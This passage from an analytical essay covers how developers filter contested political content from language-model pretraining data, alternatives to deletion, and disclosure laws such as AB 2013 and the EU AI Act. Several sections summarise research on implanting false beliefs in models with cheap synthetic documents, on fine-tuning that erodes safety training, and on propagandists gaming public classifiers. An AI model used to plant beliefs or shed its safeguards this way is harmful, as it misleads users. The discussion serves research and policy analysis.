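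Christian and colleagues did not study left and right, so this shows only that inheritance is possible. Model size offers another hint. The leftward preference usually grew with size in the 2024 experiment, and Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that larger chatbots with no special training on truth also sided more with left-leaning parties on a German voting-advice questionnaire. Researchers could help settle the matter by training the same Pythia models on the same statements with the "true" and "false" labels assigned at random. If those models preferred left-leaning statements too, learning the truth would not be the cause.

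The political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, are a further problem. Most express values, so there is no correct answer for a truth-trained model to find. Some pairs are also poorly matched. In one, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 was instructed to match the statements in style and length, but the prompt in its appendix includes no such instructions.

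When another model checked the statements GPT-3.5 wrote, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. This suggests that GPT-3.5 wrote the right-leaning statements less distinctively, so a reward model might have been responding to awkward writing rather than to the political positions.

A reward model also differs from a pretraining filter. It scores short answers, and its scores influence how a finished model responds, whereas a filter scores long web pages and decides which of them a model is trained on. A small difference in average scores might hardly affect what a filter with a lenient threshold removes, or it might remove many more of one side's pages if most of them scored close to the threshold. The experiment is still a reason for caution, because a classifier trained only on uncontroversial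 facts could pick up a political preference that nobody put in the labels. Developers can check for one by running the classifier on better-matched pairs.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained small classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activity whether it was processing a true or a false statement. The training statements came from Wikipedia articles and covered uncontroversial subjects, such as the genre of a well-known film. The researchers then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and gave it 360 controversial statements on subjects such as climate change and election integrity. The classifiers' truth ratings slanted towards the politics of the assigned persona.

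The test gave the model a political role, which a data team wouldn't normally do. But it shows that a classifier's accuracy on plain facts doesn't guarantee that it measures truth on contested ones. A developer who tests a truth filter only on facts about films and capital cities could miss this problem.

### Whether the truth leans left

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. In Hagendorff's view, honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right more often rejects, and avoiding harm fits left-wing values better than right-wing ones. On this argument, researchers who try to remove the lean are working against honesty.

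The point about climate and vaccines is fair, because a filter that removes denials of well-established science will remove more documents from whichever side publishes more of them. But the reward-model experiment that Hagendorff cites in support fits the argument poorly. The left-leaning preference was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, although there is no scientific consensus that unions are good. On taxes and the death penalty, the preference was right-leaning.

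Expert opinion sometimes goes against the left. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked its panel of economists whether limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York. About four in five disagreed, and almost none agreed. A filter that followed expert consensus could therefore remove more left-wing text on housing and more right-wing text on vaccines.

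Hagendorff also attributes political bias mainly to post-training rather than pretraining data. That is hard to reconcile with Lerner and Yvon's finding that base models predict some parties' texts better than others, and that their chat versions do so to almost the same degree.

### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others, but can get closer to neutrality. They point out that a moderate position is still a position, and that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Doing nothing can also help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a decision is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

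A developer who applies no filter to pretraining data still accepts the web's imbalances, including those created by censorship, money and publishers that block crawlers.

The argument is more convincing about outcomes than about procedures. No corpus can give every view a share that everyone accepts, but a labeller can apply the same test to both sides without claiming that the test is free of values. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar in a section on alternative views, where they accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already agree on a value such as tolerance.

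"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or take a side and disclose its bias. A whole system can treat all users and political subjects consistently, reflect each user's politics, or disclose its general leanings. Across the market, people can choose among models with different biases.

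Some of the eight can be applied to selecting pretraining data, although none is a rule for doing so. Under consistent treatment, a filter would wrongly remove the same share of each side's sound documents, so *w* would be equal for A and B. Presenting all reasonable views would mean keeping enough text for a model to learn each one. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about which views are reasonable. They also warn that giving opposing views equal space can make a weak one look credible.

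They also recognise that neutrality can conflict with truth. If the quality of information differs between viewpoints, a neutral system may have to accept worse information from one of them. In the earlier example, suppose a developer required the filter to remove 125 documents from each side. If it still removed 35 of B's sound documents, it could catch only 90 of B's 300 false ones. The corpus would then contain 210 false documents from B and 20 from A. American federal buyers ask for both truth and neutrality under Executive Order 14319, and a vendor that took neutrality to mean equal removal could fail on truth.

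Hagendorff objects that developers shouldn't want neutrality at all, because it implies indifference to harm and gives false or cruel positions undeserved weight. This is a good argument against giving every claim equal space, but a weaker one against requiring equal error rates. Under that requirement, a developer can remove any number of false documents from one side, as long as the filter wrongly removes sound documents from both sides at the same rate. People can also disagree about the death penalty without either side being indifferent to harm.

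These approximations are hard to measure even in finished chatbots. Fisher and colleagues tested several and found that GPT-4o presented more than one view in 99% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21%. But the researchers decided which kind of answer was desirable for each type of question, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. In a small check, people agreed with its classifications 75% of the time.

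## What can be done instead of deleting disputed text

Developers who can't fully separate truth from viewpoint will sometimes delete pages they should have kept. They can limit the damage by keeping disputed text and changing how the model learns from it, or by adding other text.

| Option | What the developer changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a source's weight | How often its pages appear in training | Very little computing, but someone must rate the source |
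| Label the text | A line before each page giving its source or date | Almost none if the crawl kept this information |
| Add context | A rebuttal or explanation alongside the claim | Writing and checking the added text |
| Add missing viewpoints | New documents from the scarcer side | Finding, licensing or translating them |
| Correct the model later | Post-training only | Prompts and judges for each kind of dispute |

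Most of the relevant experiments concern abusive language or dangerous biology, where people largely agree on how a model should behave. Their findings about what a model can learn probably apply to contested claims too, but those about how to correct a model apply less well, because people disagree about the correct answer.

### Lowering a source's weight

Suppose a partisan site supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 pages on a topic. If the developer samples only a quarter of the site's pages, the site's share falls from 10% to 2.7%, but the model still trains on its arguments.

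This isn't always better than deletion. Take a source whose main claim is 80% likely to be false, and suppose that wrongly losing the source would do four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Keeping everything and deleting everything then have the same expected harm, 0.8. If every page matters equally, keeping half also costs 0.8. But if losing half the pages does only a quarter of the harm of losing them all, the cost of keeping half falls to

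0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Weighting therefore helps most when a source's pages largely repeat one another.

There is some evidence that developers discard too much low-rated text. Varshney and colleagues took pages from well below the usual quality threshold and selected among them by properties such as depth of reasoning. The selected pages gave results 22.3% better on reasoning and 19.5% better on coding than unselected pages from the same tier. The researchers did not test weights or disputed subjects, but a low overall score is a poor reason to drop a page.

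### Labelling the source and date

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each page with its web domain by adding a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before the text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the label. For the last tenth of training, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them.

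A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The unlabelled final stage was essential, because a model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

The labels also let users steer the model. Starting a prompt with a trivia site's address instead of 4chan's raised the score on a commonsense test from 53.6% to 60.9%. With labels, a model might learn that Russian state outlets write "rejoined" and Ukrainian ones write "annexed", without blending the two. Dates could help it distinguish the CDC's 2024 page on vaccines and autism from the 2025 version at the same address.

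Replacing the sites' addresses with random strings worked just as well, so the benefit came from grouping documents by site, not from the sites' reputations. A developer can therefore label documents by source without judging how reliable each source is.

It is less clear whether a model gives more weight to a reliable source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) used one random tag to mark statements that agreed with other training examples and another to mark statements that contradicted them. The model later absorbed new statements more fully when they had the reliable tag, though it also absorbed some with the unreliable tag.

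Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found no such effect from ordinary signs of authority. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents supporting a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. It made no difference whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none.

The results are compatible, because only the model in the first study had seen examples showing which tag to trust. On a contested claim, a model's main evidence of a source's reliability is whether the source agrees with the rest of the corpus. Labels could therefore teach a model to discount a source that is right but in the minority.

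Labels may also make models worse at handling short prompts, and many political questions are one line long. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer. Gao and colleagues didn't study how labels interact with post-training, so the benefits of labels might not last in a finished chatbot.

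### Adding a rebuttal or context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful text with rewriting it. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and had a Llama model rewrite pages rated 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explained the danger. They turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then created moral lessons based on those dialogues.

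The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text and gave them the same kind of safety post-training. It then trained them further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
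| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added too | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added too | 20.0% |

In experiments by Maini and colleagues, deleting unsafe text without doing anything else gave the worst result. They think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding a warning tag to unsafe passages during pretraining reduced the rate of unsafe responses to about 8%.

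This is good evidence for adding context instead of deleting text when the aim is for a model to refuse harmful requests. But a good answer to a disputed claim usually explains the claim, and the study's methods would be poorly suited to that. A text scores 2 points on its rubric for briefly mentioning political beliefs or controversial topics, so much ordinary political writing would qualify for rewriting. Rewriting also involves removing or rephrasing "propaganda-like content", and it could turn an essay in favour of rent control into a warning about it.

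Rewriting can also make the facts less specific. One example turns a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and child. The published opening of the conversation mentions neither the city nor the year.

A developer could leave a page that makes a contested claim intact and add a reply that quotes the claim, attributes it and gives specific evidence. If the dispute is unresolved, the other side's page needs a reply too. None of these experiments tested this approach, and it would be expensive at scale. *Safety Pretraining* included 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

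### Adding missing viewpoints

Suppose a corpus has 9,000 pages from side A of a dispute and 1,000 from side B, and the developer wants B's share to be 25%. The developer can delete 6,000 of A's pages or add 2,000 of B's. Adding pages keeps all the original text, but someone still has to justify the 25% target.

The amount of text needed may be small. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to treat a false claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating 40,000 such documents cost about $80. When the documents were more varied, models did no better on direct questions but applied the claim much more in related reasoning. Two thousand copies of one opinion piece might therefore teach a model to repeat a view without applying it in related reasoning.

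These were factual claims added to finished chatbots, but a viewpoint mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining data would probably need more text to have an effect. The low cost is also a risk, because a lobby group could produce 40,000 documents as easily as a developer could. Text written by people who hold the view is safer than a model's imitation of them, but it may exist only on paper, behind a paywall or in another language.

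### Keeping the text and correcting the model later

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers should keep toxic text in the training data and deal with the toxicity after pretraining. They trained versions of the small model Olmo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

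| Stage or method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering here means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The 4chan text made the base model more toxic but also made its toxicity easier to remove, apparently because the model had formed a clearer internal representation of it. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then declined. Strong steering reduced toxicity to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

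*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already found that toxicity filtering makes a model less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Similarly, a model may need to be trained on propaganda to recognise it. But developers can agree that a model should be less abusive, whereas there is no agreement on which way to steer its views on immigration.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to treat political sides alike without choosing one. For each topic, a model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. A judge model places the answer from the model being trained on a scale between them, and the reward is highest at the midpoint. An evasive answer earns little even if it is balanced. Training on a second set of prompts rewards direct, thoughtful help.

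In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, then compared how it answered matched requests, such as requests to criticise socialism and to criticise capitalism. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the results.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tone and framing for both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness across both sides | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Equal treatment on a separate public test | 82% | 98% |

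The trained model scored better on all three measures than every leading chatbot tested. The "Helpfulness Consistency" score is less informative than its name suggests, because it averages the answers separately and would not show which side got worse help, though a separate test does compare the two sides. The topics are mostly American, the conversations have one turn, and any slant in the sample answers becomes part of the definition of balance.

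Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus position. They intend the method to leave consensus positions unchanged, but the reward has no separate term for accuracy. A developer therefore has to keep settled facts out of the pairs.

Correcting false beliefs after training may be harder than correcting tone. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false, the models mostly kept the implanted beliefs. Only claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were fragile.

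### What a model no longer knows after deletion

Post-training also can't draw on knowledge that a filter has kept out of the pretraining data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a block list, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

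The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but scored near chance when they had to complete answers about the removed subject. Further training on 300 million tokens of related text didn't restore the knowledge. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. A model trained without one side's arguments might similarly be able to explain them after a web search, but not from memory.

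O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity. Disputed text contains both, so removing it could leave a model ignorant of an argument while hardly changing its tendency to take a side.

### A corpus of Holocaust denial

Suppose a web crawl contains 20,000 pages denying the Holocaust. Many repeat the argument of Fred Leuchter, an American designer of execution equipment who took samples from the walls at Auschwitz in 1988. Leuchter wrongly argued that the samples contained too little cyanide for the rooms to have been gas chambers.

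A student may meet this argument online and ask a chatbot about it without mentioning the Holocaust. To answer well, the model has to recognise the argument, identify its source and give the specific reply. It can't do this if it has learned only that denial is false and hurtful. The reply is that killing people takes a much lower concentration of cyanide than killing lice, so the gas chambers needed less of it than the rooms used for delousing clothes. Cyanide also stays near the surface of a wall, so the laboratory diluted it by grinding up thick samples.

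The model can get most of what it needs from rebuttals. In 2000 a British court rejected David Irving's libel claim against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, and its judgment sets out many denialist arguments beside the evidence against them. The denialists' pages mainly add their style, which often imitates scholarship. The 4chan experiment gives some reason to keep examples of that style, but it measured abuse, so its results may not apply to politely written denial.

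A developer could therefore keep the judgment, historians' work, Nazi records and survivors' testimony at full weight, and sample perhaps a few hundred of the denialist pages. Each of those pages would carry a source label and a reply to its claims. The developer would also add the viewpoints of victims whose testimony is scarce online, for example in Yiddish. Consistency training should not treat denial as one of two sides, because the midpoint between denial and the historical record is still false.

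*Safety Pretraining* names the Holocaust as a topic a model should learn about. But its rubric gives conspiracy theories and extremist beliefs 4 points, so its method would turn many of these pages into refusals. The student would then get a refusal when a short explanation of the chemistry would help.

There is still a good case for deleting the denialist pages. If the main claim is 99.9% certain to be false, then under the rule for weighing mistakes, removal is better unless wrongly removing a page does at least 999 times as much harm as wrongly keeping one. That rule leaves out a false page's value as an example, but the 20,000th page has little of that value. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, and a model that memorises such pages might reproduce them.

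Correction in post-training is also fragile if the developer releases the model's files. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model that relied on post-training for safety complied with harmful requests almost four times as often after the mathematics training. Deleting the disputed text wouldn't stop someone from teaching a released model denial, but at least the model wouldn't have learned it from the developer's corpus.

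A small developer that can't afford to write and check replies could reasonably delete all 20,000 pages, as long as its filter keeps the rebuttals that quote them. A topic filter like the one Tilde used on Russian text wouldn't meet that condition, because it would remove the court judgment and the survivors' testimony along with the denial.

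## What developers disclose and what a usable record contains

Few developers publish their filtering rules and the pages they rejected. Without both, outsiders can't check whether a filter meant to remove Holocaust denial also removed pages that rebut it.

### Fully open projects

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3's training data, filtering code and quality classifier along with the model. It also published the pool of web pages it made its final selection from, so anyone can read the 6.5 billion pages it rejected in that last step. The pool doesn't include pages removed earlier by the block list, the heuristic rules or deduplication. To recover those, an outsider would have to download the original snapshots from Common Crawl and rerun the filtering code.

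For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face published the rubric, Llama's scores for the labelled pages, the trained classifier, and the corpus before and after filtering. Someone who suspects the rubric favours one side of the minimum-wage debate could extract every FineWeb page on the subject and compare those that scored above 3 with those that scored below. For the multilingual successor to FineWeb, Hugging Face also published many of the pages its filters removed.

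Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of Apertus, a 2025 model. Its developers applied publishers' current crawler blocks to older web snapshots as well, and in several languages they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier scored as most toxic. Because they published the toxicity rule, critics can see that it removes 5% of the documents in each of those languages, however mild the text is.

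*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) adapts FineWeb's filters for an Arabic corpus and charts the share of pages left after each one. It also reports results from training a small model on text from each of four stages of filtering. Average accuracy on Arabic benchmarks was 33.61% with unfiltered text, 34.00% with about half the filters, 33.65% with all of them, and 34.03% after deduplication. Differences this small may be due to chance. But with these figures published, an Arabic speaker who thinks the later filters discard good writing can point out that those filters brought no visible benefit.

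Open data also lets independent researchers ask questions that the developer didn't. Because Dolma 3 is open, Ceron and colleagues could measure its political leaning from a sample of 473,837 documents. They had few other corpora to choose from, since many open models share data. Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with the open model SmolLM3 and two large ones with Apertus. Of the three model families in the study, only Olmo 3 was released with its post-training data and copies of the model from intermediate stages.

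Even in a fully open release, the code contains a filter's threshold but not the names of the people who set it or the objections they overruled.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models usually don't release their training text. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

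Some developers still disclose a good deal in their technical reports. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection shows how much general English web text it lost at each stage.

| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| After removal of exact copies | 100.8 trillion | |
| After removal of near-copies | 47.0 trillion | 53% |
| After heuristic rules | 14.9 trillion | 68% |
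| After the quality classifier | 6.7 trillion | 55% |

Reflection also explains how it chose the heuristic rules. A program tried many candidates and calculated how much each would raise the average quality score of the remaining text. The team inspected the documents that the leading candidates would remove before picking one. To train the classifier, Reflection wrote a prompt for a judge model, which labelled several hundred thousand pages. Reflection tested the judge on hand-labelled pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects.

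An outsider couldn't repeat this work exactly, because Reflection's text extractor is proprietary and some of its pages came from commercial suppliers. The percentages also combine all subjects. A classifier that removes 55% of English text might remove 40% of one side's pages on a dispute and 70% of the other's, and the total wouldn't show the difference.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was unusually direct in *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) about how it handled contested topics. It said it had filtered "contentious content," such as values influenced by regional cultures, out of the pretraining corpus so that the model wouldn't take sides on controversial subjects. It blamed this filter for the model's weak results on a set of moral questions that it associated with American values. Three annotators who answered 420 of those questions often disagreed with one another and with the answer key.

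DeepSeek deserves credit for reporting both the filter and a drawback of using it. But it didn't list the topics it considered contentious or publish the share of text it removed. A reader can't tell whether the filter took out arguments about gun ownership, the status of Taiwan or both.

### Closed models and the transparency index

Developers of closed models publish system cards or model cards that mainly cover capabilities and safety tests. In the 2025 cards for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, each company described its pretraining filters in a few sentences. OpenAI mentioned filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content. Anthropic mentioned deduplication and classification. Google listed deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, which it said made the data more reliable. That was the closest any of the three descriptions came to mentioning accuracy, and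 none of them covered contested topics or lists of sources.

Closed developers can be more specific when they want to. In August 2025 Anthropic published an account of an experiment that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The experiment compared several classifiers and measured how filtering affected the model. Few people object to removing instructions for making nerve gas, so Anthropic risked little by describing the filter. A similar account of a filter for claims about immigration would attract far more criticism.

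In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether each had disclosed enough about its main model, which they selected in spring 2025. Companies did badly on training data, averaging 31% for disclosing how they acquire data and 15% for disclosing its properties, such as size, languages and subjects.

| Company | Data acquisition (12 indicators) | Data properties (5 indicators) |
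|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Without IBM, both averages fall considerably, to 25% and 8%. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data, since Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released weights and scored poorly.

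Three other indicators cover filtering. A company earns them by disclosing which methods it uses to process its data, what each is for, and how it carries them out. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources, including these three. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34, all for data acquisition, so it also earned none for filtering.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues also made the test stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged. The fall in cooperation is clearer, since 30% of the companies asked for a report agreed to provide one, down from 74% the year before.

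None of the 100 indicators covers a filter's error rates or how it treats different viewpoints. A company could therefore score 100% and still leave the public unable to tell whether it had filtered text about a dispute fairly.

### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. From 2 August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

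The Commission published a template in July 2025. A provider lists its large public datasets, describes its other types of source, and names the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can name fewer. A provider must also explain how it respects copyright opt-outs and what it does to remove illegal content. Any other details about how it processes the data are optional.

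A filter for Holocaust denial, which is a crime in several member states, might therefore appear in the summary under illegal content, but a filter for claims about the minimum wage need not appear at all. The list of domains helps only a little. If a newspaper is missing from it, the developer may have blocked the site, the publisher may have blocked the crawler, or the site may be too small to be listed.

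xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 shows how coarse the answers can be. Its figure of more than 10 trillion tokens is just the highest of the template's three bands, so the entry would be identical for 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion.

The Act does require providers to document filtering, but in a separate technical file that regulators can request and the public can't. The file must cover how providers selected and cleaned the data and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep one unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

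### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the requirements of California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the system's training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers releases back to 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

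One of the 12 topics is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why. This comes closer to covering filtering criteria than the European summary does, but a developer might satisfy it by writing only that it filtered its data to improve quality. The 12 topics don't explicitly include thresholds, source lists or error rates.

| Legal duty | Sources | Filtering | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
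| EU public summary | Main datasets and most-scraped domains | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content only | Everyone |
| EU technical file | Origin of the data and how the provider selected it | Methods of cleaning and filtering | Regulators, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners of datasets | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Everyone |

American federal agencies may also question vendors about pretraining, and Chinese companies report on their training data to the authorities, but neither arrangement informs the public.

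The first California filings are brief. According to Popular AI, OpenAI covers all its systems in a single summary, which lists broad sources of data, including public material, partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI also names broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Readers can't tell from such broad categories whether a particular newspaper or forum was on a block list, or from a single summary of all systems whether a filter changed between models.

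xAI sued to stop the law on 29 December 2025. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, the company relies on three amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and work out where a system's biases may come from.

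On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's disclosure law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The federal appeals court for the western states heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to comply.

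California's argument about bias supports more disclosure than its law requires. A summary of sources can alert people to a possible slant, but two developers could produce very different corpora from the same crawl. To trace a bias to its cause, a user would also need to know what each developer removed.

### Arguments against fuller disclosure

Developers' first objection to disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI told the court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for some sources. If a company discovers that an obscure archive greatly improves a model's mathematics, a competitor that learns of the archive could license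 it too.

In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objects that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own trade secret. This objection is incomplete because American law can protect a collection as a secret even if each item in it is public. A better objection is that information about fairness has little commercial value. A rival can't build a better model by learning that a filter wrongly removed 9% of one side's pages about vaccines. IBM also disclosed enough to earn every point for data and still sells its models, although it competes for business customers rather than the largest chatbot audience.

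Disclosure can also expose a company to copyright claims. Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage openness about data, and they note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified just nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A company facing large damages has a motive to leave things out, so a public summary needs some outside check.

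A record of filtering creates less of this risk than a list of works does, because it can give a rule, a topic and some percentages without naming any title. It also mostly describes pages that the model didn't train on, though a copyright owner might still object that the developer copied those pages to filter them.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help people who plant text. If a developer publishes its classifier, a propagandist can test drafts on it and submit only those that pass. If it publishes its block list, the operators of a network like Pravda will know which sites to abandon. The risk is real, but secrecy offers limited protection. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has been public since 2024, and anyone can guess that calm, encyclopedic prose tends to score well. Developers can also reduce the risk by waiting to publish a filter until they have finished collecting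 the corpus. Nobody can add text to that corpus afterward, so the filter can only help people prepare for the next crawl.

A developer could therefore publish the rule, the error rates and a sample of rejected pages, and show the full block list and classifier to independent auditors in confidence. This would also work for a developer that licenses a list it may not publish, as NewsGuard's licence requires.

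Politics is another likely reason for companies' silence, though they rarely mention it. Critics can quote the reasons that Tilde published for its Russian filter, and an American company that published a list of blocked news sites could expect the kind of attention that the FTC gave NewsGuard. But secrecy also makes an unfair choice of sites harder to challenge.

Columbia University's Knight Institute argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers, in a July 2026 brief supporting California that it describes on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The point applies most strongly to contested topics, because customers can discover on their own that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic, but not that its training data left out one side of an argument.

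### A record for one decision

The usual model for documenting data is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The idea came from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its performance. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. They also state whether they kept the raw data, which an auditor would need.

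A datasheet describes a whole dataset, but a corpus may result from hundreds of decisions. For a contested topic, a developer should also keep a short record of each filtering rule. In the following example, the developer and audit results are invented, but the scientific review and the CDC's position are real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Childhood vaccines cause autism. |
| Rule | Remove a page if its author asserts this as the main point. Keep pages that quote the claim to reject it and pages that oppose compulsory vaccination on other grounds. |
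| Weight of mistakes | Wrongly removing a page is four times as bad as wrongly keeping one. |
| Who decided | The head of pretraining data, advised by two epidemiologists and a paediatric neurologist. All four names are public. |
| Evidence and date | A WHO committee reviewed 31 studies in November 2025 and found no causal link. Contrary position: the CDC says that studies have not ruled one out. Checked on 12 October 2026. |
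| Share removed | 180,000 of 2.4 million pages on childhood vaccines (7.5%). |
| Audit | Four readers, two for and two against compulsory vaccination, judged 400 removed pages and 1,000 kept pages. |
| Wrongful removals | 20% of removed pages lacked the fault. |
| Sound pages removed, by viewpoint | Against compulsory vaccination: 9.4%. For it: 0.4%. |
| False pages missed | 13%. |
| Dissent | One reader wanted to suspend the filter. Opponents of compulsory vaccination often mention autism without asserting a link, and the classifier confuses the two. |
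| Decision | Use the filter for this training run and retrain the classifier before the next. |
| Review date | 12 April 2027, or sooner if a major new study appears. |
| Appeal | Anyone may submit a page. Someone outside the data team replies within 30 days and publishes the result. |

The figures by viewpoint come from scaling up the samples. Each of the 400 removed pages stands for 450 others, and each of the 1,000 kept pages stands for 2,220. The readers found 56 sound pages against compulsory vaccination among the removed pages and 110 among the kept ones:

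removed: 56 × 450 = 25,200

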